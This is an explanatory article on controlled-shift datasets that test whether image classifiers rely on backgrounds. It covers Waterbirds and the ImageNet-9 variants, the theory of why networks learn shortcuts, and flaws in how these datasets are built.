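# Controlled shift datasets: testing whether vision systems rely on image backgrounds

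## What a controlled shift test is

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cow" or "camel". Developers train one by running many labelled pictures through a neural network and adjusting its internal numbers until its output mostly matches the labels. The trained network may respond to the animal, but it may also respond to something that usually appears with the animal, most often the background. A controlled shift dataset helps researchers find out which. Its maker decides how often each object appears with each background, changes that frequency between the training and test pictures, and keeps everything else as constant as possible.

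### The cow on the beach

The standard example is a cow by the sea. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows three photographs of cows, each with the five labels ranked highest by Clarifai, a commercial tagging service. For cows on an Alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a beach picture, the labels included water, beach and seashore but no animal. For another waterside picture, the closest label was "mammal".

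The three photographs from 2018 are only anecdotal evidence, but the same paper also measured a classifier's errors on pictures from camera traps. Biologists fix these cameras in one place, and an animal's heat or movement triggers them. Beery and colleagues trained the classifier on pictures from ten sites in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures taken on other days at those sites and on pictures from nine new sites. With 15 kinds of animal to choose from, the classifier mislabelled 19.06% of pictures from the familiar sites and 41.04% from the new ones. The mix of species was similar in both test sets, so it probably does not explain the difference.

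Someone who had tested only at the familiar sites would have reported the 19% and had no reason to worry. Developers usually test in roughly this way. They shuffle their pictures, set some aside before training, and score the network on those. This catches memorisation, because a network that has merely stored its training pictures does badly on new ones. But it cannot catch a reliance on grass, because if the photographers found their cows on grass, the cows stand on grass in both the training and the test pictures.

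*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy case of the same problem. The researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could classify these pictures using at least three cues: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or position. All three work well on held-out pictures with the same layout, so a good score on those pictures doesn't show which one the network uses. This network had learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around.

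A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. The core feature is the part of the image that defines the label, such as the cow's body. The background attribute is the recorded type of background, such as grass or sand, though in an X-ray it can be an object such as a chest tube. A spurious correlation is a link between the label and the attribute that holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. A shortcut is a decision rule that uses a spurious correlation, so it works in training but fails when the correlation changes.

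The correlation is thus a property of the data, and a shortcut exists only when a model bases its decisions on that correlation. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines this distinction formally. It also separates correlations by origin. Some exist in the world, such as water birds spending more time near water. Others come from how the data was collected, such as when only the water bird pictures carry a photographer's signature.

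### What changes and what stays fixed

Write x for the image, y for its label and a for its background attribute. The probability of meeting a particular combination then splits into three factors:

p(x, y, a) = p(y) × p(a given y) × p(x given y, a)

The three factors correspond to choosing an animal (y), choosing a background for that animal (a), and taking a picture of that animal on that background (x). A controlled shift changes the second factor, p(a given y), and holds the third, p(x given y, a), fixed. Cows may appear on sand far more often in the test than in training, but a picture of a cow on sand looks the same in both. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) bases its whole framework on the assumption that changing the mix of attributes does not change the process that turns attributes into images. Its test sets contain every combination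 of attributes equally often. *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026) uses the term "correlation shift" for this design.

Statisticians already had names for several other shifts, and it helps to see how this one relates to them.

- In covariate shift the images change but the correct label for any given image does not. A summer-trained classifier meets snow.
- In label shift the classes change in frequency, while each class looks as it did before. The farmer sells half the cows and buys camels.
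- In concept shift the labelling itself changes. Zhang, He and colleagues (2022), in *NICO++*, give the example of a circle that belongs to class A in training and to class B in the test, which no model could get right without being told.

A controlled background shift is normally a covariate shift, because a clearly visible cow should be labelled "cow" on any background. For a model that uses only the background, it amounts to a concept shift, because grass used to go with "cow" and now goes with "camel" just as often. The distinction is less clear when the animal is a distant blur. The background is then part of the evidence about what the animal is, so changing how often each animal appears on each background changes the most probable label.

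### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 1,000 training pictures, half of cows and half of camels. Of the 500 cows, 475 stand on grass and 25 on sand. Of the 500 camels, 475 stand on sand and 25 on grass. The correlation strength, the share of each class that appears on its usual background, is 95%. The pictures fall into four groups, each made up of all the images that share one label and one attribute: cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on sand, and camels on grass.

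Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the network settings that give the lowest average error over all 1,000 pictures. Each group counts in proportion to its size, so the 50 pictures with unusual backgrounds carry a twentieth of the weight.

Training might produce any of these three rules. The first labels everything on grass a cow and everything on sand a camel, ignoring the animal. The second uses only shape and is right 90% of the time on any background. The third uses both shape and background, and is right 99% of the time on usual backgrounds and 60% of the time on unusual ones.

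| Test set | Background only | Shape only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out, same proportions as training | 95% | 90% | 97% |
| Balanced, all four groups equal | 50% | 90% | 79.5% |
| Fully reversed, 95% of cows on sand and 95% of camels on grass | 5% | 90% | 62% |
| Worst group | 0% | 90% | 60% |

If a share q of the test pictures have the usual background, a rule's accuracy is q times its accuracy on those pictures plus (1 − q) times its accuracy on the rest. The background-only rule is always right on the usual pictures and always wrong on the others, so its accuracy is q. The reversed set here swaps the training proportions, which leaves 5% of the pictures on their usual background, so the rule scores 5%. If none were left, it would score zero. The bottom row gives worst-group accuracy, which is a rule's accuracy on the group it handles worst. The background-only rule scores zero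 on this measure because it gets every cow on sand and every camel on grass wrong.

A developer choosing by held-out accuracy would pick the background-only rule (95%) over the shape rule (90%), even though the background-only rule ignores the animal. Its accuracy drops to 50% on the balanced set, which reveals the problem, but random guessing would also score 50%. The reversed set gives stronger evidence because the rule scores only 5% there, far lower than guessing would, so it must be using the background.

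Real networks tend to resemble the mixed column most. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) reports 97.3% average accuracy but 60.0% on the worst group after ordinary training on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land and water scenes.

### Controlled and natural shift datasets

All this requires being able to set the proportions at will, which usually makes the images less realistic. *Control+Shift* (Friedman and Chowers, 2024) describes the available datasets as having either artificial-looking images and a shift of known kind and severity, or real images and a shift that nobody knows much about.

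Natural shift datasets take their images from different real places, times or devices. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) brings together ten of them, assembled with help from specialists in each field. Its camera-trap set has 203,029 photographs of 182 species from 323 cameras. A standard model's macro F1, a score out of 100 that gives rare and common species equal weight, fell from 47.0 on cameras in its training data to 31.0 on new ones. Such shifts clearly happen in practice, but the cause of the fall is much harder to identify because lighting, colour, camera angle, vegetation and the frequency of each species all vary from camera to camera along with the background.

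The 2018 camera-trap figures show the same difficulty. When Beery and colleagues cropped each picture to a box around the animal, the error dropped to 8.14% at familiar sites and 19.56% at new ones, which narrowed the gap from 22 points to about 11. A tight crop leaves little scenery, so lighting or camera type presumably accounts for some of the remaining gap, but the data are not enough to confirm this.

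Accuracy can also drop because the new pictures are harder. Koh and colleagues discuss a model that finds wheat heads in photographs of European fields and is then used on fields in North America. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and dense wheat is harder to count whatever the model trained on. To account for this, they train a second model on a mixture that includes some pictures from the new region, and compare both models on the same test fields. The second model scored 63.3% and the original 49.6%, so the shift itself accounts for roughly 14 points. Koh and colleagues included only datasets with a large drop in WILDS, and left out others where they found no appreciable drop, including one on driving scenes across locations. WILDS is therefore good evidence that natural shifts can hurt performance, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do.

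A controlled dataset makes it easier to identify why a vision system fails. If two images show the same cow and only the field behind it differs, the background is the likely cause of any change in the system's prediction. However, the result may not carry over outside the test. Koh and colleagues warn that robustness to synthetic shifts need not transfer to real ones.

Some datasets, such as NICO++, fall in between. Zhang and colleagues searched the web for phrases like "dog sitting on grass" and had two annotators check every picture. They kept 232,400 photographs out of more than a million, covering 80 categories in ten shared contexts. Experimenters can draw from this pool in any proportion, so they control p(a given y) while using real pictures. However, other features of the image can change with the context. The "water" context includes swimming, and a swimming dog differs from a sitting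 one in posture and in how much of its body is visible.

*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) went further by controlling how its photographs were taken. The researchers paid people to photograph household objects at home, with the background, rotation and viewpoint assigned at random, and collected 50,000 images. Classifiers of the time did 40–45% worse on these images than on ImageNet, the standard benchmark. Because all three factors varied together, this drop does not isolate reliance on backgrounds, but each image's settings are recorded, so researchers can analyze the factors separately.

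### When background is legitimate

People use the background to recognise objects, so a good classifier need not ignore it. In *Putting visual object recognition in context* (2019), even considerably blurred surroundings helped people recognise an object. Blurring the object itself usually impaired recognition more, although it affected far fewer pixels. *When Pigs Fly* (2021) reports that normal surroundings help most with small objects and that wrong ones make recognition worse. Enlarging an object to two, three or four times its proper size should have made it easier to see, but people did worse because it no longer fitted the scene. Geirhos and colleagues note that missing context impairs people's recognition much less than networks'.

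Backgrounds affect current models differently. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), a study of 35 models, reports that removing an object's natural background reduced performance by 12 to 16 percentage points. In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), seeing the scene helped one model that takes both images and text and hurt another. InternVL named 76% of objects correctly with the scene masked and 91% with it visible, while LLaVA named 71% correctly with the scene masked and 62% with it visible.

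*Spawrious* (2023) proposes that a background feature becomes harmful when it is enough to trigger a label with no such object in the picture. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, six representative models still gave the right label for 13.3% of pictures after the object was removed. The *Spawrious* criterion seems slightly too strict, because a classifier that must label every picture has no label for an empty field, and the animal usually found there is then a reasonable guess. It is more worrying when a classifier calls a cow in plain view a camel because of the sand, and the reversed set tests for that.

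Researchers do not agree on the principle either. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) sorts 287 papers by the reasons given in them for objecting to a correlation. The most common reason, given in 44% of the papers, is that the correlation fails to generalise to new data. The others are that it is irrelevant to the task (36%), that it does harm (28%), and that a person would not use it (18%). A paper can give several reasons. A controlled shift test is directly relevant to the first reason. The rest depend on what the system is for. If the job were to sort photographs by habitat, the water would be the core feature and the bird the distraction.

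Whether a network's reliance on the background is a problem can depend on where the network is used. A camera trap classifier can keep benefiting from the background as long as the camera isn't moved, and if it is used only at the ten familiar sites, its error is 19%, rather than the 41% at unfamiliar sites. Even at a familiar site, it would probably do worst on an animal that had never appeared there before, which may be the animal biologists most want to know about.

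## Why image classifiers learn the background

A network can learn to use the background even when the animal alone is always enough to determine the label. A model with only two features can show how this happens.

### A model with two features

Let y = +1 stand for a cow and y = −1 for a camel, and reduce each picture to two numbers. The core feature equals 0.2y, so it is 0.2 for every cow, −0.2 for every camel, and never wrong. The small value stands for a shape that is harder to pick out than the scenery. The background is +1 for grass and −1 for sand, and it matches y in 95% of pictures, as in the earlier example of 1,000 cows and camels. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results:

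score = w_core × core + w_background × background

A positive score means "cow" and a negative score means "camel". Training starts with both weights at zero and adjusts them step by step to lower the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y × score)), averaged over all the pictures. This loss is large when the score has the wrong sign.

At each step, gradient descent multiplies y × feature for every picture by the probability the model gives to the wrong label, then averages the results. It changes the weight by that average times a step size. At the start, the model gives each label a probability of one half. For the core feature, y × feature is always 0.2, so the average is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. For the background, it is +1 in 95% of pictures and −1 in the other 5%, so the average is 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.45.

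With a step size of 1, a cow on grass now scores 0.02 + 0.45 = 0.47, and a cow on sand scores 0.02 − 0.45 = −0.43. The model therefore has 95% training accuracy but classifies every cow on sand as a camel and every camel on grass as a cow, even though the data include a feature that predicts the label perfectly.

After that the 50 unusual pictures begin to count for more, because the model gives a high probability to the wrong label on each of them. The background weight stops growing and the core weight slowly catches up:

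| Steps | Push from the core | Push from the background | Score of a cow on sand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.45 | −0.43 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 2.6 | −2.1 |
| 600 | 1.8 | 1.8 | about 0 |
| 10,000 | 5.1 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| 100,000 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 6.0 |

The model takes about 600 steps to classify the unusual pictures correctly, largely because the core feature is faint. If that feature were y instead of 0.2y, the first step would give weights of 0.50 and 0.45, and a cow on sand would already score slightly above zero.

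With unlimited training, the model would end up relying on the core alone. The margin is the value of y × score on the picture where the model does worst, with the overall size of the weights held fixed. If the core contributes c and the background contributes b, this value is c + b for common pictures and c − b for unusual ones. Any reliance on the background lowers one of the two, so the maximum-margin solution sets b to zero. On data like these, gradient descent moves towards that solution, but only at a logarithmic rate. In the table, the background's push never falls below about 1.5, and it becomes less important only because the core's push grows by a little over 2 for every tenfold increase in training.

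### Statistical and geometric skew

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, call this effect statistical skew. It comes purely from how often each combination appears. They solve a version in which the core feature equals y and the loss is exp(−y × score). If p is the share of pictures with matching backgrounds and t is the number of steps times the step size, then

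w_core + w_background = ln(1 + 2pt)

w_core − w_background = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)

When p is 95%, the background weight is 24% of the core weight at t = 1,000 and still 11% at t = 1,000,000. When p is 50%, the background weight is always zero.

To test the effect in real networks, Nagarajan and colleagues built training data whose only flaw was how often a misleading cue matched the label. They took 30,000 handwritten digits, to be sorted into 0–4 and 5–9, and gave each image an extra channel that was either fully on or fully off. In the control set, every digit appeared twice, once with the channel matching the label and once with it not matching. For the skewed set, they duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. The duplicates contained no new information, but the network trained on the skewed set did worse when the channel changed at test time. A deeper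 network behaved the same way on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with coloured lines as the misleading cue. But on the photographs, even the network trained on the control set was not completely robust, which the researchers suspect has to do with how neural networks learn.

Statistical skew fades with training, however slowly, but geometric skew persists because it changes the maximum-margin solution itself. Geometric skew arises because some animals are harder to see than others. Suppose the core feature is still always right, but its size varies between pictures because some cows are small or half hidden. Among the 950 pictures with the usual background, the faintest animal has a core value of 0.02. Among the 50 unusual pictures, which happen to include no such hard case, the faintest has a value of 0.2.

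A rule that used only the core would need a weight of 50 to give the faintest animal a score of 1. A rule that also used the background could give every training picture a score of at least 1 in the right direction with a core weight of about 9.1 and a background weight of about 0.82. The maximum-margin solution uses the background because it meets this requirement with the smallest weights. If the faintest cow were shown on sand instead of grass, its score would drop from 1 to about −0.64 and the rule would misclassify it as a camel, an error that more training would not fix.

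Nagarajan and colleagues prove a general form of this for linear classifiers. They compare the size of the weights needed to fit only the unusual pictures using the core with the size needed to fit all the pictures using the core. If fitting the unusual pictures takes much smaller weights, the classifier must rely heavily on the background. If the two sizes are nearly equal, it can rely on the background only a little. They also find that the required weights grow with the number of training images, for both digits and photographs. They suspect this is because larger sets contain more rare and difficult cases, but they do not prove it.

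In one experiment, a linear classifier had to predict a person's level of obesity from a table of health records. The training set was selected to include 581 people whose use of public transport matched the label and only 10 whose use did not. The maximum-margin classifier trained on these people scored 99.5% on test records where the link held and 57.2% where it was reversed. When trained on the original records, which had almost no such link, the classifier gave transport about a fifteenth as much weight.

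In another of their experiments, colour had no link to the label. They tinted about 99.9% of the training pictures of cats and dogs bluish and the rest greenish, then tested a network on greenish pictures only. Its accuracy fell by at least 20 points. They attribute this to the difference between the blue and green channels, which gives a usable copy of the animal in nearly all the training pictures but has its sign reversed in the greenish ones. A dataset can thus mislead a network even when counting labels by colour reveals no link between the two.

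Both skews operate in tasks that Nagarajan and colleagues deliberately made easy, where the core feature always predicts the correct label and a straight line can separate the classes by it. The researchers prove that linear models in such tasks do not rely on the background when neither skew is present. Earlier explanations had assumed either that the core feature was unreliable or that the background was simpler to learn. Models can rely on the background without either condition, although both are often true of photographs too.

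### What decides which cue a network uses

How much a network learns about objects depends heavily on how reliably another cue predicts the label. Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, put a coloured border around CIFAR-10 images, with one colour for each class, and varied how often the border had the right colour. They then tested a small network on the images without borders. Accuracy was 78.2% when half the training images had the right border, 74.8% when 80% did, 58.5% when 95% did, and 10.2% when all did, which is about what guessing among ten classes would give. The drop from 95% to 100% is by far the largest, so the network learned a good deal about the objects even when only a few borders were wrong.

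But reliability can't be the only factor in which cue a network learns. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on simple drawn shapes whose colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the label perfectly. One class might contain only small blue triangles, for example. They then tested the networks on all the other combinations, where the cues disagreed, to see which cue each network used. A fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all relied on colour, with nearly 100% accuracy when colour defined the right answer. For the fully connected network and the transformer, accuracy on the other cues was close to the 33% expected by chance. The result held across ten random starting points. When the researchers excluded colour from the competing cues, the networks mostly used size.

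Their explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple functions. They measured each cue's simplicity by training progressively smaller versions of the convolutional network and recording how many parameters it needed to learn that cue alone. Colour took 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. Theoretical work they cite suggests that far more settings of a network's parameters produce simple functions than complex ones, so training is more likely to reach a simple one. Consistent with this, when they disturbed the parameters of a network that relied on shape and retrained it, it tended to switch to colour as the disturbance grew. Four cues are a small basis for a general law, and the measures did not agree completely. The convolutional network relied on size over shape, and size took fewer parameters to learn,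 but a reliance on shape survived larger disturbances than a reliance on size.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. In one experiment, each image showed a circle and a square whose colours both carried information about the label. When the circle was made more available by covering four times as much of the picture as the square, a standard convolutional network relied on it too heavily, even when its colour was the less reliable cue. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the animal does, so availability is a plausible reason for their influence.

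The same group then trained the network on bird pictures from Waterbirds, keeping the bird 99% predictive of the label and varying how predictive the background was. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on pictures where bird and background agreed and fell where they conflicted. A statistically ideal classifier would also make some use of the background, but the network's accuracy shifted much more than the ideal classifier's. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background and removing the background's colour each improved accuracy on the conflicting pictures.

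Predictivity and availability are not fully independent in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rises as its correlation with the label rises. When a dataset contains several shortcuts, the availability measure misses those that the network learns later.

### Model size and memorised exceptions

A large network can also memorise the cows on sand. If it labels 950 pictures by background and stores the remaining 50 individually, it reaches 100% training accuracy without learning much about cows. It would still mislabel a new cow on sand, but the training figures would not show this.

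*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) studies networks with more parameters than they need to fit their training data. It analyses a model with two noisy features, in which the core feature is centred on the correct label for every example and the spurious feature is centred on the wrong label for the minority. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* cites work on such networks and states that they are especially prone to shortcuts because they may memorise the exceptions. This fits with geometric skew, where it is also easier for a classifier to handle a few unusual pictures separately. However, the theorem of Nagarajan and colleagues does not depend on the number of parameters, so memorisation by large networks can add to the problem without being its only cause.

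A network's depth also seems to affect how much it relies on shortcuts. Hermann and colleagues used artificial data in which the shortcut was much more available but slightly less predictive than the core feature, and found that adding layers made networks rely on the shortcut more.

### Where the linear account stops

The two-feature model is linear: it only multiplies and adds. Hermann and colleagues found that linear models, once trained, show little undue reliance on the more available cue, but that adding a single layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce this reliance. The linear model in the cow and camel calculation did use the stronger cue first, but that calculation concerns the early steps of training, and the same model gradually corrects itself. So the linear account explains why a classifier starts by relying on the background, but it doesn't fully explain why a deep network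 keeps doing so.

Hermann and colleagues derive a rule for which cue has more influence on a very wide two-layer network with ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. The network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger α × μ, where α is the factor that scales the cue's size in the input and μ is the distance of each class's average from zero, which is larger for more predictive cues. A cue that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04, so the less reliable cue has more influence once its α is about 1.24 times the other's. In a linear network, scaling a cue up doesn't change this measure of influence.

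The derivation uses several approximations, and the difference between the cues first appears in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure, so it gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size in a real classifier. The experiments with trained networks are stronger evidence that the bias matters.

### Whether networks later abandon shortcuts

If the two-feature model eventually corrects itself, a deep network might do so too. Truong and Truong propose that it does, under a common training setting called weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step. They assume that a solution based on a shortcut needs larger weights than one based on the object. Weight decay would then slowly push the network from the first to the second, after a delay proportional to

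(1 / (step size × decay strength)) × log(V_shortcut / V_object)

where each V is the sum of the squared weights. They call this a norm-hierarchy transition. It should happen only at intermediate strengths, because weak decay leaves the shortcut in place and strong decay stops the network from learning anything.

Their results on the bordered CIFAR-10 images, where the border matched the correct class 95% of the time, only partly support this. An 18-layer network with batch normalisation, a common way of rescaling signals between layers, behaved as predicted. Its accuracy on images without borders was 73.9% with weak decay, 78.1% with intermediate decay and 74.7% with strong decay. The small six-layer network instead did better the weaker the decay, scoring 58–69% with weak decay, 55–58% with intermediate and 26–44% with strong. The predicted link between decay strength and delay did not appear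 either.

Shrinking weights also do not show that a network has dropped a shortcut. When Truong and Truong replaced batch normalisation with a similar method, group normalisation, the weights shrank just as much, but accuracy was only 50.5%. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group stayed between 7.2% and 9.3% whatever the decay strength. That test used the small network, which may never have learned to tell the birds apart, so it provides little evidence about larger models.

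Truong and Truong's theory also rests on a questionable assumption, that the shortcut needs larger weights than the solution that ignores the background. Under geometric skew, networks keep the shortcut because it allows *smaller* weights. Truong and Truong also contradict their own definition when they explain why training reaches the shortcut first, because there they treat the shortcut as the solution with smaller weights. Which solution needs larger weights probably varies with the dataset, so for now it would be unwise to count on longer training or stronger weight decay to remove a reliance on backgrounds.

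### How a background cue spreads through the layers

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, examine what happens to a background cue inside a trained network as it processes a single picture. They take a picture of a bird, make a copy with the background removed or replaced, and run both through the network. At a chosen layer, they overwrite the original picture's internal values at the background positions with those from the altered copy, then let the network finish its computation. They repeat this separately for every layer.

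Locality measures the share of the internal difference between the two versions that is still located where the background was. Withdrawability measures the share of the background's effect on the prediction that the replacement undoes. If removing the background from the picture lowers the score for "waterbird" by 4 points, and replacing the values at some layer lowers it by 3, withdrawability at that layer is 0.75. Wang and Lu say a cue has locked in once withdrawability falls below a threshold and stays there for several layers.

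They tested a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on Waterbirds and on UrbanCars, a dataset of cars with a misleading background and a misleading object nearby. The depths in the table are fractions of the whole network:

| Dataset and network | Locality fell first | Cue locked in | Median depth of lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 84.7% | 90.8% | 0.61 |
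| Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 | 88.5% | 93.1% | 0.57 |
| UrbanCars, ResNet-50 | 79.6% | 86.2% | 0.66 |
| UrbanCars, ViT-B/16 | 82.9% | 89.4% | 0.62 |

In most cases, information about the background starts spreading to other positions while replacing the original region still undoes most of its effect. Replacing the region stops working around 60% of the way through the network, when the values at the bird's own position may already carry information about the water behind it. The best correction before this lock-in gave a worst-group accuracy 6.1 to 8.6 points higher than the best one after it.

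Some lock-in is unavoidable because a classifier has to combine the whole picture into one label, which has no spatial layout. The depth at which lock-in happens is therefore more informative than whether it happens. The percentages cover only pictures where removing the cue clearly lowered the score for the predicted class, so they don't measure how often these networks rely on backgrounds. However, they show that blanking out the background region late in a network is a poor test of whether the prediction depends on it. Changing the background in the picture itself avoids this problem because the network never receives the original cue.

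## Building test images by cutting and pasting

The simplest way to give an object a new background is to cut it out of one photograph and paste it onto another. This lets the dataset's maker pair any object with any background while still using real photographs. But the pasted edges may be visible and the combinations odd, and a classifier may react to those as well as to the new background.

### The procedure

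1. Segment the object by marking which pixels belong to it. Doing this by hand for thousands of pictures is slow, so some makers let a program do most of it. For *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), an annotator spent just over four hours roughly marking the birds in 287 pictures, and a detector trained on these handled the rest.
2. Choose a pool of scenes for each background type, such as forests for land and lakes for water.
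3. Divide the objects into training, validation and test sets, so that no object appears in more than one.
4. Fix the correlation strength and assign the training backgrounds to match. At 95%, 19 of every 20 waterbirds get water.
5. Paste each object onto its scene.
6. Balance the test set by putting half of each class on each background.

### Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues took the birds for Waterbirds from CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 species with a mask for every bird. They labelled seabirds (such as albatrosses, gulls and terns) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. They took the backgrounds from Places, a large collection of scene photographs, using oceans and natural lakes for water and bamboo and broadleaf forests for land.

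In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. Sagawa and colleagues kept CUB's official test pictures for testing and set aside a fifth of its training pictures for validation, which means choosing settings such as the length of training. *ExMap* (2024) gives the resulting group sizes:

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
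| Landbirds on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| Total | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |

The test set balances the backgrounds within each class, but it has 3.5 landbirds for every waterbird. A network that always predicted "landbird" would get 78% of the test images right, but its worst-group accuracy would be 0% because it would misclassify every waterbird.

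Balancing the test set makes the measured accuracy on rare groups much more precise. With the training proportions, only about 64 of the 1,284 test waterbirds would be on land, and a measured accuracy of 60% on them would have a margin of error of about 12 points. The balanced set has 642 waterbirds on land, which reduces the margin to about 4 points.

Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training set when they compute average accuracy. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of that set, so getting 40% of them wrong lowers the average by less than half a percentage point. Worst-group accuracy can therefore fall to 60.0% while the average stays high.

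The balanced validation set is less realistic. A developer who set aside a fifth of the skewed training pictures would have about 13 waterbirds on land for validation, while the Waterbirds validation set has 133. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that tuning for the worst group would be harder and noisier in that case.

*Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) regenerated Waterbirds from the published procedure and notes that its copy may differ slightly from the original because of random seeds. Small differences between published Waterbirds scores may therefore come from differences between copies of the dataset.

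### Faults in the labels and the pasting

*MaskTune* (2022) reports that Waterbirds labels some landbirds as waterbirds because their species names are similar, and provides a corrected version. A list of CUB species in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) marks the Eastern Towhee, Western Meadowlark and Western Wood Pewee as water birds, but the Green-tailed Towhee as a land bird. The errors probably came from searching species names for "tern", which appears in both "Eastern" and "Western".

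If Waterbirds contains these three errors, they affect about 87 test pictures, or 7% of the test waterbirds. A network that correctly classified a meadowlark in a forest as a landbird would be marked wrong in the waterbirds-on-land group, as would a network that used only the forest background. However, the same species are mislabelled in the training data, so a network can learn them as exceptions.

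CUB has labeling errors of its own. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) used corrected labels for CUB and found that 119 training and 133 test pictures, about 2% of the collection, belonged to none of its 200 species. Many of these errors probably don't matter for Waterbirds, since a sparrow labeled as the wrong species of sparrow is still labeled a landbird.

The published pasting procedure doesn't match a bird's size or lighting to its new scene, so a small bird can look as large as a tree. Pasting can also leave a hard outline where the mask ended. These flaws occur in all four groups, so they don't reveal the label on their own. But they make the images less like real photographs, and a network may do worse on them for that reason alone.

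A loose mask is potentially more serious, because it leaves a rim of the original background around the bird. If waterbirds mostly came from photographs of water, that rim would still indicate the right label after the bird was pasted onto a forest. A network could then appear to recognise the bird while relying on the leftover water.

An object's size in the image can itself be a shortcut. In *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023) found this shortcut in a dataset of lemons, where the photographer had mostly photographed bad lemons close up and good ones from further away.

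### The ImageNet-9 variants

Networks tested on Waterbirds are trained on its own skewed pictures. To test networks trained on ordinary photographs instead, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built several altered versions of one set of ImageNet pictures for *Noise or Signal*. They released the test sets with a public competition, the Backgrounds Challenge.

The base set, ImageNet-9, has nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each class has 5,045 training and 450 test pictures. ImageNet had boxes around objects but no masks, so Xiao and colleagues used GrabCut, a program that estimates an object's outline. They then checked the test pictures by hand and removed very bad cut-outs and those that kept much of the old background.

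The last column below gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on a larger set of unaltered pictures from the same classes. Random guessing would be right 11% of the time.

| Variant | Object | Background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged | 96.3% |
| Only-BG-B | Box around it filled with black | Unchanged | 34.0% |
| Only-BG-T | Box filled with strips of background | Unchanged | 43.6% |
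| No-FG | Outline filled with black | Unchanged | 55.8% |
| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black | 84.1% |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From another picture of the same class | 89.9% |
| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From a picture of a random class | 75.6% |
| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From a picture of the next class in the list | 71.2% |

The network still classifies many objects correctly after they are removed, so the background carries information. But removing an object can leave clues behind. In No-FG, the black area has the object's shape, which probably explains the higher score. A black box still shows the object's rough size. To estimate how much such clues help, Xiao and colleagues tested a network trained only on objects against black. It scored about 23% on the background-only pictures, twice the rate expected from guessing.

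Filling the box with strips avoids the black rectangle. Xiao and colleagues chose not to fill the box using a neural network, because the network might have learned to complete a picture of a flower by adding an insect.

### Controlling for paste artefacts

The ResNet-50's accuracy falls 20.7 points between Original and Mixed-Rand, but this drop can't all be attributed to the misleading backgrounds. Every Mixed-Rand image was also made by cutting out the object with GrabCut and pasting it onto a new background, which can leave rough edges, missing parts of the object and traces of the old background.

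Mixed-Same images are also made by cutting and pasting, but their new backgrounds still match the object's class. The ResNet-50 scores 6.4 points lower on them than on the originals, and a further 14.3 points lower on Mixed-Rand. Pasting leaves equally rough edges in both sets, so only the 14.3-point drop, called the background gap, can be attributed to the class of the background.

Some of the 6.4-point loss may come from the background rather than from bad pasting, though. "Bird" covers 52 ImageNet categories, so a bird in Mixed-Same can be pasted into a habitat that suits a quite different bird. The background gap leaves out any such loss.

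Xiao and colleagues measured gaps of 13 to 22 points for five networks trained on the nine classes and 6 to 14 points for five trained on all of ImageNet. They could not fully explain the difference. Training with finer classes narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points, and using more pictures of the same classes had no noticeable effect.

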